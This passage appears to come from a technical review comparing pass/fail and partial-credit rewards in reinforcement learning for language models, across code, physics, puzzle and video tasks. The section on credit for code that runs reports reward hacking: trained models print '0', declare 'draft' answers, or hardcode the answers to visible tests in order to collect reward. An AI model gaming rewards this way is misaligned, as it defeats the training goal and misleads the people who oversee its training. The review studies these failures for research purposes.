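It is harder to say what makes one failure more worth reinforcing than another. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) offers a clear standard for unfinished answers. If the only reward is 1 for final success, the value of any point in a rollout is the policy's probability of succeeding from there, and a step's advantage is the change it makes to that probability. A step that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 should receive a credit of 0.2.

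A finished answer has no such probability left. Program A from the median example crashes on an empty list no matter how many other tests it passes. Its score of 0.75 is useful only if making program A more likely also makes correct programs more likely.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, express this in a formula for a simplified policy. Each possible answer y has a list of features φ(y). The policy gives the answer a raw score, or logit, by weighting and adding those features, and a higher logit means a higher probability. When training takes very small steps, the logit of y changes at the rate

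Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. Here π(z) is the probability of z, A(z) is its reward minus the policy's average reward, and the last term measures how far the features of z and y overlap. Suppose that y is a correct program and z is a near miss with an above-average reward. If both sort the list in the same way, their features overlap, and reinforcing z raises y as well. If they have nothing in common, reinforcing z does nothing for y's logit, and if the overlap is negative, it lowers it. In a real network the corresponding quantity is the overlap between gradients, where researchers have measured conflicts in code training.

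### Reward variance and learning speed

A correct ranking is not enough for fast learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the rewards of the policy's likely answers are close together. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold reduction in variance therefore multiplies this minimum by ten. It is only a minimum, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, which are computed over every possible answer instead of a sample.

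The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a separate reward model as the ground truth. They compressed the ground-truth scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.11. The policy improved more slowly with this reward than with learned reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one pass through the data, a reward's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, and the average of its variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations are based on a handful of reward functions. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the policy learned to exploit their errors.

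In theory, partial credit can raise or lower the variance of the reward, depending on the success rate. A binary reward with success rate q has a variance of q(1 − q), which is only 0.0099 when q is 0.01. The pass rates of the four median programs have a variance of 0.031, although none of the programs is correct. But when q is 0.5, the binary reward has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1, so partial credit can only reduce it.

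Before Mehta and colleagues trained their coding model, its median failed attempt on one benchmark passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. If half of a policy's rollouts succeed and the rest all score 0.86 instead of 0, the reward variance falls from 0.25 to 0.005. GRPO would restore the gap between success and failure in this simple case because it divides by the standard deviation. The warning therefore applies most directly to training recipes that don't normalize rewards this way.

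Partial credit can also slow learning by reinforcing near misses too strongly. In the formula from Shang and colleagues, an answer's influence on training is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so a common answer with a middling reward can have more influence than a rare one with a high reward. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, one near miss has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 0.5, and everything else scores 0, the average reward is 0.151. If the answers share no features, the near miss's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.349 = 0.105, and the correct answer's at 0.001 × 0.849 = 0.0008. The near miss's logit rises more than a hundred times as fast, and the correct answer becomes even rarer.

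Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long, and that giving the near miss a low reward can speed up learning. The stall occurs only if the near miss scores above the policy's current average. If it scores below that average, training generally makes it less likely, so a small amount of partial credit can be harmless. They conclude that partial credit can hurt when the starting policy is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct answers than correct ones.

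That describes most hard prompts, including those where groups with no reward signal are the best argument for partial credit. The two arguments conflict because they make different assumptions. With exact gradients, a binary reward always reinforces the correct answer, however rare it is. In practice, an answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, and a binary reward gives no signal in the rest. The example also assumes that the near miss and the correct answer share nothing, although two attempts at the same program often share most of their code. The proof shows that partial credit can trap a policy, but not that a pass/fail reward would reach the correct answer any sooner in real training.

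### Which added rewards leave the goal unchanged

Researchers worried about misleading intermediate rewards long before language models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include the example of an agent that learns to drive in circles because its designers reward movement towards a goal without equally penalizing movement away from it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the added rewards that avoid this problem. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state of the task. For a step from state s to state s′, the permitted extra reward is

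F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Adding F leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Any other form of extra reward will change them in some environment, so without further knowledge of the task, only this form is safe. The Brown University (2024) slides on the theorem explain the case without discounting: the extra rewards must add up to zero around any loop, which leaves no profit in going in circles. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward transformations that preserve the best policies.

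Suppose a coding agent writes the median function in several drafts, and the potential is the share of the four tests that the current draft passes. Moving from an empty file to program A earns +0.75. When the task ends, the potential must return to the same fixed value, usually zero, whatever the final answer, so submitting program A earns −0.75. The extra rewards cancel out, leaving only the pass/fail result of 0.

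Shaping of this kind is therefore safe but useless for GRPO with one total reward per rollout. It can help only a method that assigns credit to separate steps. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store a value estimate for every action, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting with different estimates. GRPO stores no such estimates, so shaping cannot give it a better starting point.

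A rubric score on a finished answer generally falls outside the theorem because the answer keeps its partial credit, so Program A ends with 0.75 instead of 0. This doesn't necessarily change the best policy. If only correct answers get full marks and the model can always produce one, doing so still earns the highest reward.

Graded and pass/fail rewards can favour different behaviour when the policy can't succeed reliably. Suppose a policy can write a program using either an ambitious approach, which passes every test 30% of the time and otherwise passes none, or a cautious one, which always passes exactly three quarters of the tests. A binary reward favours the ambitious approach, by an average of 0.3 to 0, while a pass-rate reward favours the cautious one, by 0.75 to 0.3. Someone who needs a working program should prefer the ambitious approach, since they can run it again until it succeeds.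 For a medical reply that a patient will read only once, reliably meeting three quarters of the criteria may be better, as long as the reply doesn't omit something critical, such as advice to call an ambulance.

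## Experiments where the model already succeeds some of the time

Xiaomi's MiMo and several other projects have trained code models on partial credit for unit tests, but usually as one part of a larger training method, so their results don't show what the partial credit contributed. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Nanjing University isolated its effect by training the same models once on a binary reward and once on a pass-rate reward, with every other setting the same. By the end of training, their main model had found a fully correct program for about three quarters of its training problems.

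### A controlled comparison on programming problems

The training set had 3,521 contest and interview problems from two public collections, LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, and the test set had 403 newer ones. Each training step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. A run lasted 768 steps, or almost 790,000 scored programs and about 14 passes through the training set.

Li and colleagues trained three models with GRPO. The main one was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The others were Qwen3-4B, which also reasons at length before it answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model that doesn't. Li and colleagues also trained the main model with RLOO, a similar method that subtracts the average reward of the other 15 rollouts from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

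| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Final Pass@1 under the pass-rate and binary rewards differed by 0.3 points or less in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the binary reward finished 2.2 points ahead. When the main model was trained with GRPO, the pass-rate run improved faster at first, but the binary run caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial credit while fully correct programs are still rare.

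The two GRPO runs with the main model also learned to solve nearly the same problems. Both solved 2,650 of the training problems and neither solved 774, so they agreed on 97%. The binary run alone solved 52 and the pass-rate run alone solved 45. If partial credit had helped the model solve the harder problems, the pass-rate run should have solved many that the binary run missed.

Pass@16 was about two points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons. A single pair of runs could easily show a gap of this size by chance. On the test set, the main model solved 15 problems only with the binary reward and 8 only with the pass-rate reward, and 23 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The consistency across models makes the gap more believable, although all four comparisons used the same test problems. The gap would also be expected if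 the pass-rate reward favours cautious programs over ambitious ones, but Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

They tried two ways of improving the pass-rate reward on the main model under GRPO. Giving harder tests more weight, as MiMo does, produced 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16, no better than the plain pass rate. MiMo's developers haven't published all the details of their weighting, so this version may differ from theirs. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward afterwards produced 40.6% at pass@1 and 57.8% at pass@16, almost exactly the same as using the binary reward throughout.

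### Why the extra signal did little

Many programs passed some but not all of a problem's tests, so partial credit could add information that a pass/fail reward would miss. Li and colleagues found that, in groups where the pass-rate reward gave any signal, 47.2% of rollouts scored strictly between 0 and 1. More than three quarters of those groups contained at least three different scores.

The researchers then measured whether the signal pointed towards correct programs. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and picked out problems on which none of the 16 rollouts was fully correct. A binary reward leaves such groups silent, so this is where partial credit ought to help most. For 392 of these problems, DeepSeek R1 could write a program that passed every test. Li and colleagues computed the GRPO update from the 16 failed rollouts, applied a small step of it to the model, and recorded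 the change in the log-probability of R1's correct program:

Δ = log π′(y*) − log π(y*)

Here y* is the correct program, π is the policy before the step and π′ is the policy after it. A positive Δ means learning from the failures made this correct program more likely. Shang and colleagues describe the overlap between a near miss and a correct answer for a simplified policy, and Δ measures that kind of overlap in a real network.

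The values of Δ clustered tightly around zero. When the researchers added a correct program to each group and gave it a reward of 1, Δ became clearly more positive under both kinds of reward.

The comparison is slightly biased against partial credit. The added program was a rewritten version of y*, so it used the same method and probably much of the same code, and reinforcing it was bound to help. A problem also has many correct programs, and an update could make some of them more likely without affecting the one R1 wrote. The probe therefore shows that partial credit did almost nothing to make one particular solution more likely. The flat final scores are better evidence that it did little to make any correct solution more likely.

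Li and colleagues applied the rollouts' updates one at a time in 20 randomly chosen groups. In many groups, some updates raised the probability of the correct program and others lowered it, so they partly cancelled out. For example, one problem asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in the original grid, modulo 12345. One rollout multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous integer and divided it by each entry. This gives the right answer on small grids but takes too long on large ones, and the program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time.

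One rollout used division to compute, for each entry in a list, the product of all the other entries. Small improvements to that program don't lead to a correct one, because the usual solution instead multiplies the product of everything before an entry by the product of everything after it. Another rollout in the same group was closer to a correct solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward therefore reinforced the program that used division and penalised the one that needed only a small repair.

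To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 compare every failed program on the 392 problems with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a rule of thumb that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow. On 225 of the problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

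This figure depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. R1's original instructions included each program's pass rate, and removing that information lowered the figure to 41.9%. With stricter instructions, or with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it fell to between 21.5% and 38.9%. The criterion is also easy to meet, since one badly ranked pair among 16 rollouts is enough. A program with a different core algorithm can still lead to a correct solution, because some problems have several good solutions.

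A second measure was more consistent. On 116 of the 318 problems with both harmful and helpful programs (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. Across the other judges and instructions, this share stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. It would be about half if the pass rate carried no information and both kinds of program were equally common and never tied. The pass rate therefore seems to give some guidance, though weak, about which failures are worth reinforcing.

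That would explain why the two rewards produced such similar results. In a group with at least one fully correct program, that program gets the highest score under both rewards. In a group with none, the binary reward contributes nothing to the update, and the pass-rate reward contributes gradients that mostly cancel out.

### A similar result from Mistral

Mistral tried the same change while developing its first reasoning model, and describes it among the failed experiments in *Magistral* (2025). Its standard reward for a coding problem gave 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and another 0.9 if the program passed all 20 randomly chosen tests. The alternative made the reward proportional to the fraction of tests passed. After 250 steps with a 24-billion-parameter model, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 2% lower with the proportional reward. The model's answers also lengthened more slowly.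 This may matter because Mistral found, in a different training run, that average reward rose with the logarithm of answer length.

However, Mistral's training software discards silent groups and generates new ones until the batch is full. With the proportional reward, it discarded a third as much data and training was faster. After the same number of steps, the binary run had generated more answers and used more computing time. Given equal computing time, the proportional run could have trained for more steps, and *Magistral* doesn't report whether that would have closed the 2% gap. The Nanjing experiment avoids this problem because it used the same number of rollouts per step under both rewards, and the binary reward still did at least as well.

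### Credit for running, and for looking right

Other forms of partial credit did more damage than the pass rate, which at least measures something the developer wants. These other forms reward features that an answer can have without being any closer to correct.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained models to write programs in less common languages, such as Lua and Fortran. They normally used a binary reward. In one experiment with Qwen3-4B and Lua, they also gave a reward of 0.2 to a program that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. They presumably wanted the model to learn to write valid Lua before it could solve problems in it.

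The model instead learned to collect the 0.2 partial credit. During training, the average partial credit rose faster than the average credit for correct programs. In many rollouts, the model announced a "draft" answer and ignored the problem, for example by printing "0" and stopping. Two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out problems from the contest site Codeforces, compared with 24.8% for a model trained on the binary reward.

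A short calculation shows when the trick pays. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and crashes with probability c. Its average reward is

p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c)

Printing "0" almost always earns 0.2. A real attempt earns less than that on average whenever the success rate p is below a quarter of the crash rate c. For example, a model that solves 8% of problems and crashes on 40% averages 0.184, so it would earn more by printing "0". Crashes are common and successes are rare when the model barely knows the language, which is the situation the extra credit was meant for.

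GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so when no program in the group is correct, a partial reward of 0.2 counts for as much as a full reward. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for passing only the tests shown in the prompt, and the models learned to write the answers to those tests directly into their programs.

On a second benchmark, a multi-language version of LiveCodeBench, the two partial-credit models scored 18.6% and 20.2%. The binary model scored 23.0%, but two other binary runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so most of this difference could be chance. The Codeforces gap is much larger, and the meaningless "draft" programs are direct evidence that the models exploited the reward. The three binary runs differ by up to 3.1 points, which is also more than any pass@1 difference in the Nanjing table.

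Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model that can read diagrams, on 2,268 physics problems. The binary reward gave 1 for a final answer that matched the correct one, to within 1% for numbers. The five-part reward kept that 1 and added the three small presentation credits from the 19.6-newton example. Its fifth part subtracted 0.25 if the answer broke conservation of energy or momentum, on problems with enough data to check. Because Yang capped the total at 1, presentation credits could help a correct answer only by offsetting a conservation penalty, so nearly all the effect of the extra parts was on wrong answers.

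Yang compared the two rewards after 60 training steps, on four benchmarks with open-ended questions:

| Benchmark | Before training | Binary | Five-part | Standard deviation over three binary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% | 6.4 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% | 1.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% | 1.7 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% | 3.6 |

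The binary reward did better on three of them and effectively tied on the fourth. On multiple-choice questions, the five-part reward was ahead by at most 0.6 points. Yang trained only one model on the five-part reward, so the last column is the best available guide to how much the scores could differ by luck. By that standard, the gaps on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A seem too large to be luck. The 8.9-point gap on PhysReason is the largest but not the most convincing, because results there varied so much between runs.

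Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the open-ended answers, and the choice of judge greatly changed the absolute scores. Yang's training setup also limited how much partial credit could help. A filter removed problems that the model always or never solved, about 22% of the total, so it had already excluded most of the groups for which a binary reward would have given no training signal.

### Where graded scores did better

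*RefineRL* reports that partial credit worked better than a pass/fail reward on competitive programming. Before training, Qwen3-4B-2507 solved 62.7% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench. It reached 64.2% after training on a pass/fail reward, 68.2% when the reward was the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, and 70.4% when the reward was the square of that fraction. On a newer set of problems, the model started at 55.2% and reached 55.4% with the pass/fail reward, 59.9% with the fraction, and 61.6% with its square.

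The pass/fail run in *RefineRL* was unusual because it hardly learned anything. When the models could test and revise their programs up to 16 times, the one trained on pass/fail scored 70.6%, slightly below the untrained model's 71.3%. At Nanjing, partial credit had to beat a well-trained pass/fail model, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The training prompts may be part of the reason. In about 44% of them, the model had to fix one of its own earlier, incorrect programs. *RefineRL* notes that such fixes are rare when the prompt gives no hint of what failed. A pass/fail reward therefore probably gave no learning signal for many groups of attempts at these prompts, because every attempt in the group failed. If so, *RefineRL* is closer to the case where the model almost never succeeds, at least for much of its training data.

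*RefineRL* also counts tests differently, giving credit only for those passed before the first failure. Suppose a problem has yes/no answers and a program always prints "no". It passes about half of the tests, so a pass-rate reward gives it about 0.5. If the tests come in random order, it passes only about one on average before its first failure, so its credit under *RefineRL* is close to zero. This removes much of the reward for lucky guesses but does less to reduce the reward for slow programs. If the tests run from small inputs to large ones, a brute-force program that fails only the last 16% still gets 0.84, or 0.71 after squaring.

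Squaring accounts for only about a third of the advantage over pass/fail, and the unsquared fraction accounts for the rest. *RefineRL* includes no run with the ordinary pass rate, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from stopping at the first failure and how much came from giving any partial credit on difficult prompts.

*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used partial credit for a different purpose. Its models repair faulty programs. Training with a binary reward raised the share of programs that passed their tests after the repair, but the models kept rewriting lines that had nothing wrong with them. When given programs that were already correct, Qwen3.5-4B left 30.6% of them unchanged before training and 19.3% after it.

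Zhan and colleagues added a graded score based on checking each part of a repair separately. For each known fault, the training software starts from a correct reference repair, replaces the part that fixes that fault with the model's edit, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for that fault. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of faults that the model fixed, and precision is roughly the share of its edited lines that the repairs needed.

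| Reward, with Qwen3.5-4B | Programs passing all tests | Precision of edits | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| F1 only | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |
| Two thirds pass/fail, one third recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| Two thirds pass/fail, one third adjusted F1 | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

The graded score alone produced small, precise edits but fewer working programs. Combining it with the pass/fail reward cut the average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.0 without lowering the pass rate. The pattern was similar in larger models, where the pass rate went from 63.9% to 62.5% with 9 billion parameters and from 76.3% to 79.3% with 27 billion. With the combined reward, the 4-billion-parameter model also left a larger share of correct programs unchanged (48.0%).

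The adjustment to F1 counts any program that passes all its tests as having fixed every fault, even if its edits don't match the reference repair. Without this rule, the pass rate was lower, at 52.2%, probably because the model lost credit for valid repairs that differed from the reference.

Zhan and colleagues also chose the weights so that a passing program always gets a larger advantage than a failing one in the same group. They normalise the pass/fail reward and the F1 score separately before adding them, as in *GDPO*. After normalisation, the distance between a pass and a fail is at least 2, the value it takes when half the group passes. Two F1 scores in a group of G rollouts can be at most √(2G) apart. If λ is the weight on F1, a pass stays ahead of a fail as long as

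(1 − λ) × 2 > λ × √(2G)

With groups of six, this requires λ to be below 0.37, and they used one third. But the five-part physics reward also gave correct answers higher scores than wrong ones in most cases, so this safeguard can't be the whole explanation.

More importantly, the F1 score ranks successes as well as failures. A pass-rate reward can rank only failures, because it gives every fully correct program a score of 1. Two repairs may both pass every test while one changes a single line and the other rewrites the function, and the smaller edit is better by a standard developers care about. Ranking such repairs lets the model learn from groups in which every rollout passes, where a binary reward provides no signal because the task is too easy.

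Recall was also a better basis for giving failures partial credit than a pass rate, because it counts separate faults, and fixing one of them is real progress towards a working program. Adding recall alone produced a pass rate of 57.2%, the highest of any reward Zhan and colleagues tried with this model, but that result comes from a single run and is only about two points above the next best.

### Small models, few runs and similar algorithms

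The models in these experiments had between 4 and 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. A stronger model might write fewer brute-force programs and more that need only one small correction, which would make the pass rate a better guide. It might also find more ways to collect partial credit without solving the problem.

Few of the researchers repeated their runs with different random seeds, and Li and colleagues, *Magistral* and *RefineRL* report no such repeats of their reward comparisons. Li and colleagues also kept the learning rate and other settings fixed, which makes the comparison more controlled, but those settings may suit one reward better than the other. The evidence supports the claim that ordinary partial credit brought no large benefit on these tasks, but it is too noisy to establish that a pass-rate reward makes a model one or two points worse.

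All the experiments use GRPO, RLOO or variants that lack PPO's additional network, so every line of an answer gets the same training signal. PPO might make better use of partial credit, because its network can estimate at each point in an answer how well the answer will score. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to algorithms without such a network.

Li and colleagues also trained only on short, self-contained Python problems. The tests for such a problem mostly check one idea on different inputs, so a program that passes 84% of them may still be based on a wrong idea. In a larger software project, tests often cover separate features, so a program that passes half of them may contain half of the necessary work. Partial credit could be more informative there, but Li and colleagues leave that setting to future experiments.

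## Experiments where the model almost never succeeds

A pass/fail reward provides no learning signal until the policy produces its first success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model couldn't do the task at all. Such a reward is easier to improve on than the one in the Nanjing experiment, which already worked. Partial credit did better by a wide margin in several experiments, but in others the average reward rose while the model kept failing the task.

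### Puzzles in an invented language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something new or only makes it more reliable at what it can already do. They built DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems generated from templates. The problems are grouped into families, and problems in the same family need roughly the same strategy. The families cover competitive programming, database queries, formal proofs, simulations of bouncing balls, and a puzzle game called Manufactoria.

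Manufactoria began as a browser game in 2010. Robots enter a factory carrying strips of coloured tape, and the player has to accept some robots and reject others. The factory uses only two kinds of machine. A puller removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and a painter adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text syntax for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the syntax or the puzzles in pre-training.

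The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. It had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of them in 128 attempts. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle, or 768 programs.

With a binary reward from the start, the model learned nothing. With a pass-rate reward, its score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. The third schedule used the pass rate for about the first 100 steps and then switched to the binary reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved essentially the whole family of problems. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term from earlier research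 on networks that suddenly generalise long after they have memorised their training examples.

The warm-up seems to have made fully correct programs just common enough for the binary reward to reinforce them, though it didn't teach the model to solve the puzzles. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps. The untrained model's success rate may also have been above zero. If it failed 128 times on each of 100 puzzles, its success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02%.

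Sun and colleagues switch to the binary reward to push the model from partial progress to exact solutions. A small example shows why the pass rate can stall. Suppose one of 16 programs passes every test, and the other 15 split evenly between passing 90%, 50% and 10% of the tests. With the pass-rate reward, the correct program gets an advantage of +1.38, and each of the five programs that pass 90% gets +1.09. Together, those five receive almost four times as much reinforcement as the correct program. The binary reward would reinforce only the correct program.

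In Manufactoria, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests that call for a rejection, much like the program that always prints "no".

Li and colleagues saw no gain from the same kind of switch in ordinary code training. Their model could already solve most of its training problems, so it had less need of a warm-up. The problems also differed more from one another, so solving one contest problem may have helped little with the next. In HAS, by contrast, a strategy found by luck on any one puzzle works on the other 741.

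Sun and colleagues also saw the long plateau and sudden rise when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on HAS. On REGEX, a related family of puzzles that the small model could occasionally solve, learning was faster and steadier with a 100-step warm-up than with a binary reward alone. But one REGEX run collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles.

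Sun and colleagues skipped the warm-up on the bouncing-ball problems and used only the binary reward, because the untrained model could already solve a few of the basic ones. The success rate still jumped suddenly, to about 70% near step 200. The jump therefore doesn't require partial credit, as long as the model occasionally succeeds.

The warm-up also failed on PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria problems. The pass rate rose modestly and levelled off, but the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero. Switching to a binary reward at that point would have given every attempt a reward of zero, leaving no training signal.

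### An easy maze and a hard grid

A second comparison uses a model that generates video instead of text. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*) trained a 5-billion-parameter video model to draw the solutions to puzzles. A program then checks whether the finished video obeys the rules. The video has to trace a path from start to goal without crossing a wall in Maze, connect pairs of coloured endpoints with paths that don't overlap in FlowFree, and show boxes being pushed onto targets in Sokoban.

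The model first learned from videos of correct solutions, which brought it to 66.1% on Maze but only 2.4% on FlowFree. Over 1,000 steps of training with a binary reward, its Maze score rose steadily to 72.9%. Its FlowFree score stayed between 2.3% and 2.6%, ending at 2.5%.

Zhu and colleagues plausibly attribute the FlowFree result to the lack of successes to learn from, but a success rate of 2.4% isn't in itself too low for learning. If every puzzle had the same 2.4% chance, about a third of their groups of 16 would contain at least one success. The successes probably came from a few easy grids, which would leave far more groups without any.

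The full training method replaces the binary reward with partial credit for separate parts of each puzzle. For FlowFree, the weights are 0.35 for keeping the given endpoints in place, 0.30 for making each colour a connected region, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths between endpoints. This raised the score on FlowFree from 2.4% to 7.9% and on Sokoban from 2.9% to 6.1%. On Maze, the score was 72.2%, slightly below the 72.9% reached with the binary reward.

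The full method trained on all three puzzles together, so the reward may not be the only difference between these runs. Still, the FlowFree gain was 55 more solved puzzles out of 1,000, too many to attribute to chance in the test. The rubric that produced it gives the most weight to a criterion that a video can meet without solving the puzzle. Partial credit got learning started, but the model still failed more than nine puzzles in ten.

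### When the reward rises and success doesn't

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied the same question with a single problem from the 2025 AIME competition. It asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

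Besides a pass/fail reward, Clay and colleagues tried a reward with partial credit for five milestones:

| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Starts on a correct algebraic approach | 0.05 |
| Finds the relationships between x and y | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counts the solutions correctly for at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the pair that both cases share | 0.25 |

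A correct answer earns 1 regardless of its milestones, while 118, the result of forgetting to subtract the shared pair, earns 0.6. Later milestones are worth more, to reduce the incentive to stop at the early ones. The reward also penalizes repeated steps and a missing final answer box. A 32-billion-parameter judge model checks the milestones. Clay and colleagues call this a process reward model, but the judge reads the finished answer and the reward is a single total, so it works like a rubric with five items.

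Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training. Training with the pass/fail reward raised this to 10.2%, while training with the milestone reward raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues found that the trained model combined partial steps into solution paths that differed from their reference solution.

The difference is large, but the experiment trained and tested the model on one problem. It shows that partial credit can make a rare answer common, but it doesn't show whether the model became better at mathematics. The milestones also describe almost the whole solution, so a developer could write them only for a problem that somebody had already solved.

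For comparison, Clay and colleagues trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer, 117, until it never gave it. This version gave no correct answers in 128 attempts with either reward, but its average reward rose steadily to about 0.6 with the milestone reward.

A rollout that doesn't answer 117 can earn at most 0.6, either by answering 118 or by meeting all five milestones and still ending on a wrong number. With no correct answers, an average of about 0.6 means that almost every rollout had reached this ceiling. Someone watching only the average reward would have thought the model was making excellent progress. Rollouts at the ceiling all have the same score, so a GRPO group of them would again provide no learning signal, despite the partial credit.

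The case is artificial. Developers don't normally train a model to avoid the right answer, and the training objective penalizes drifting from the starting model, which would have discouraged the suppressed model from returning to 117. But it does prove that partial credit can reach its maximum without the model ever fully succeeding.

Clay and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which the model had to produce a famous film line about life and a box of chocolates. The partial-credit reward was 1 − D/n, where D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation and n is the length of the longer of the two. An output that stops after "chocolates", a little under halfway through the quotation, receives 0.47.

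| Model and task | Before training | After pass/fail reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Same model, correct answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B, film line | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, film line | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, film line | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, film line | 0% | 0% | 0% |

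The starting success rate alone doesn't determine whether a pass/fail reward is enough. Training with a pass/fail reward raised Qwen2-7B's success rate on the film line from 3.5% to 99.9%, but barely helped on the AIME problem, where the model started at 3.9%. Qwen3-8B never produced the film line in 10,000 attempts before training, and training with partial credit didn't raise its success rate. Almost any text of the right length shares a few letters with the line, but getting a few more letters right doesn't bring a model much closer to recalling it.

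*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a more general source of partial credit, a judge that scores the steps of a mathematical solution without seeing the answer. The training set contained 1,758 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had solved in at most three of eight attempts. After 50 training steps, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark had risen from 72.2% to 74.1%, a smaller gain than a reward based on the answer key produced. But the model had already solved more than half of the training problems at least once, so the answer-key reward had some correct solutions to reinforce.

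### Other ways to get a first success

Larger groups are the most direct alternative, but they quickly become impractical. At a success rate of 0.01%, by the silent-group formula, a group of 16 contains a success only 0.16% of the time, and an even chance of at least one success would take about 6,900 rollouts. The problem also occurs outside artificial puzzles. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a common training set, even with 32 attempts at each.

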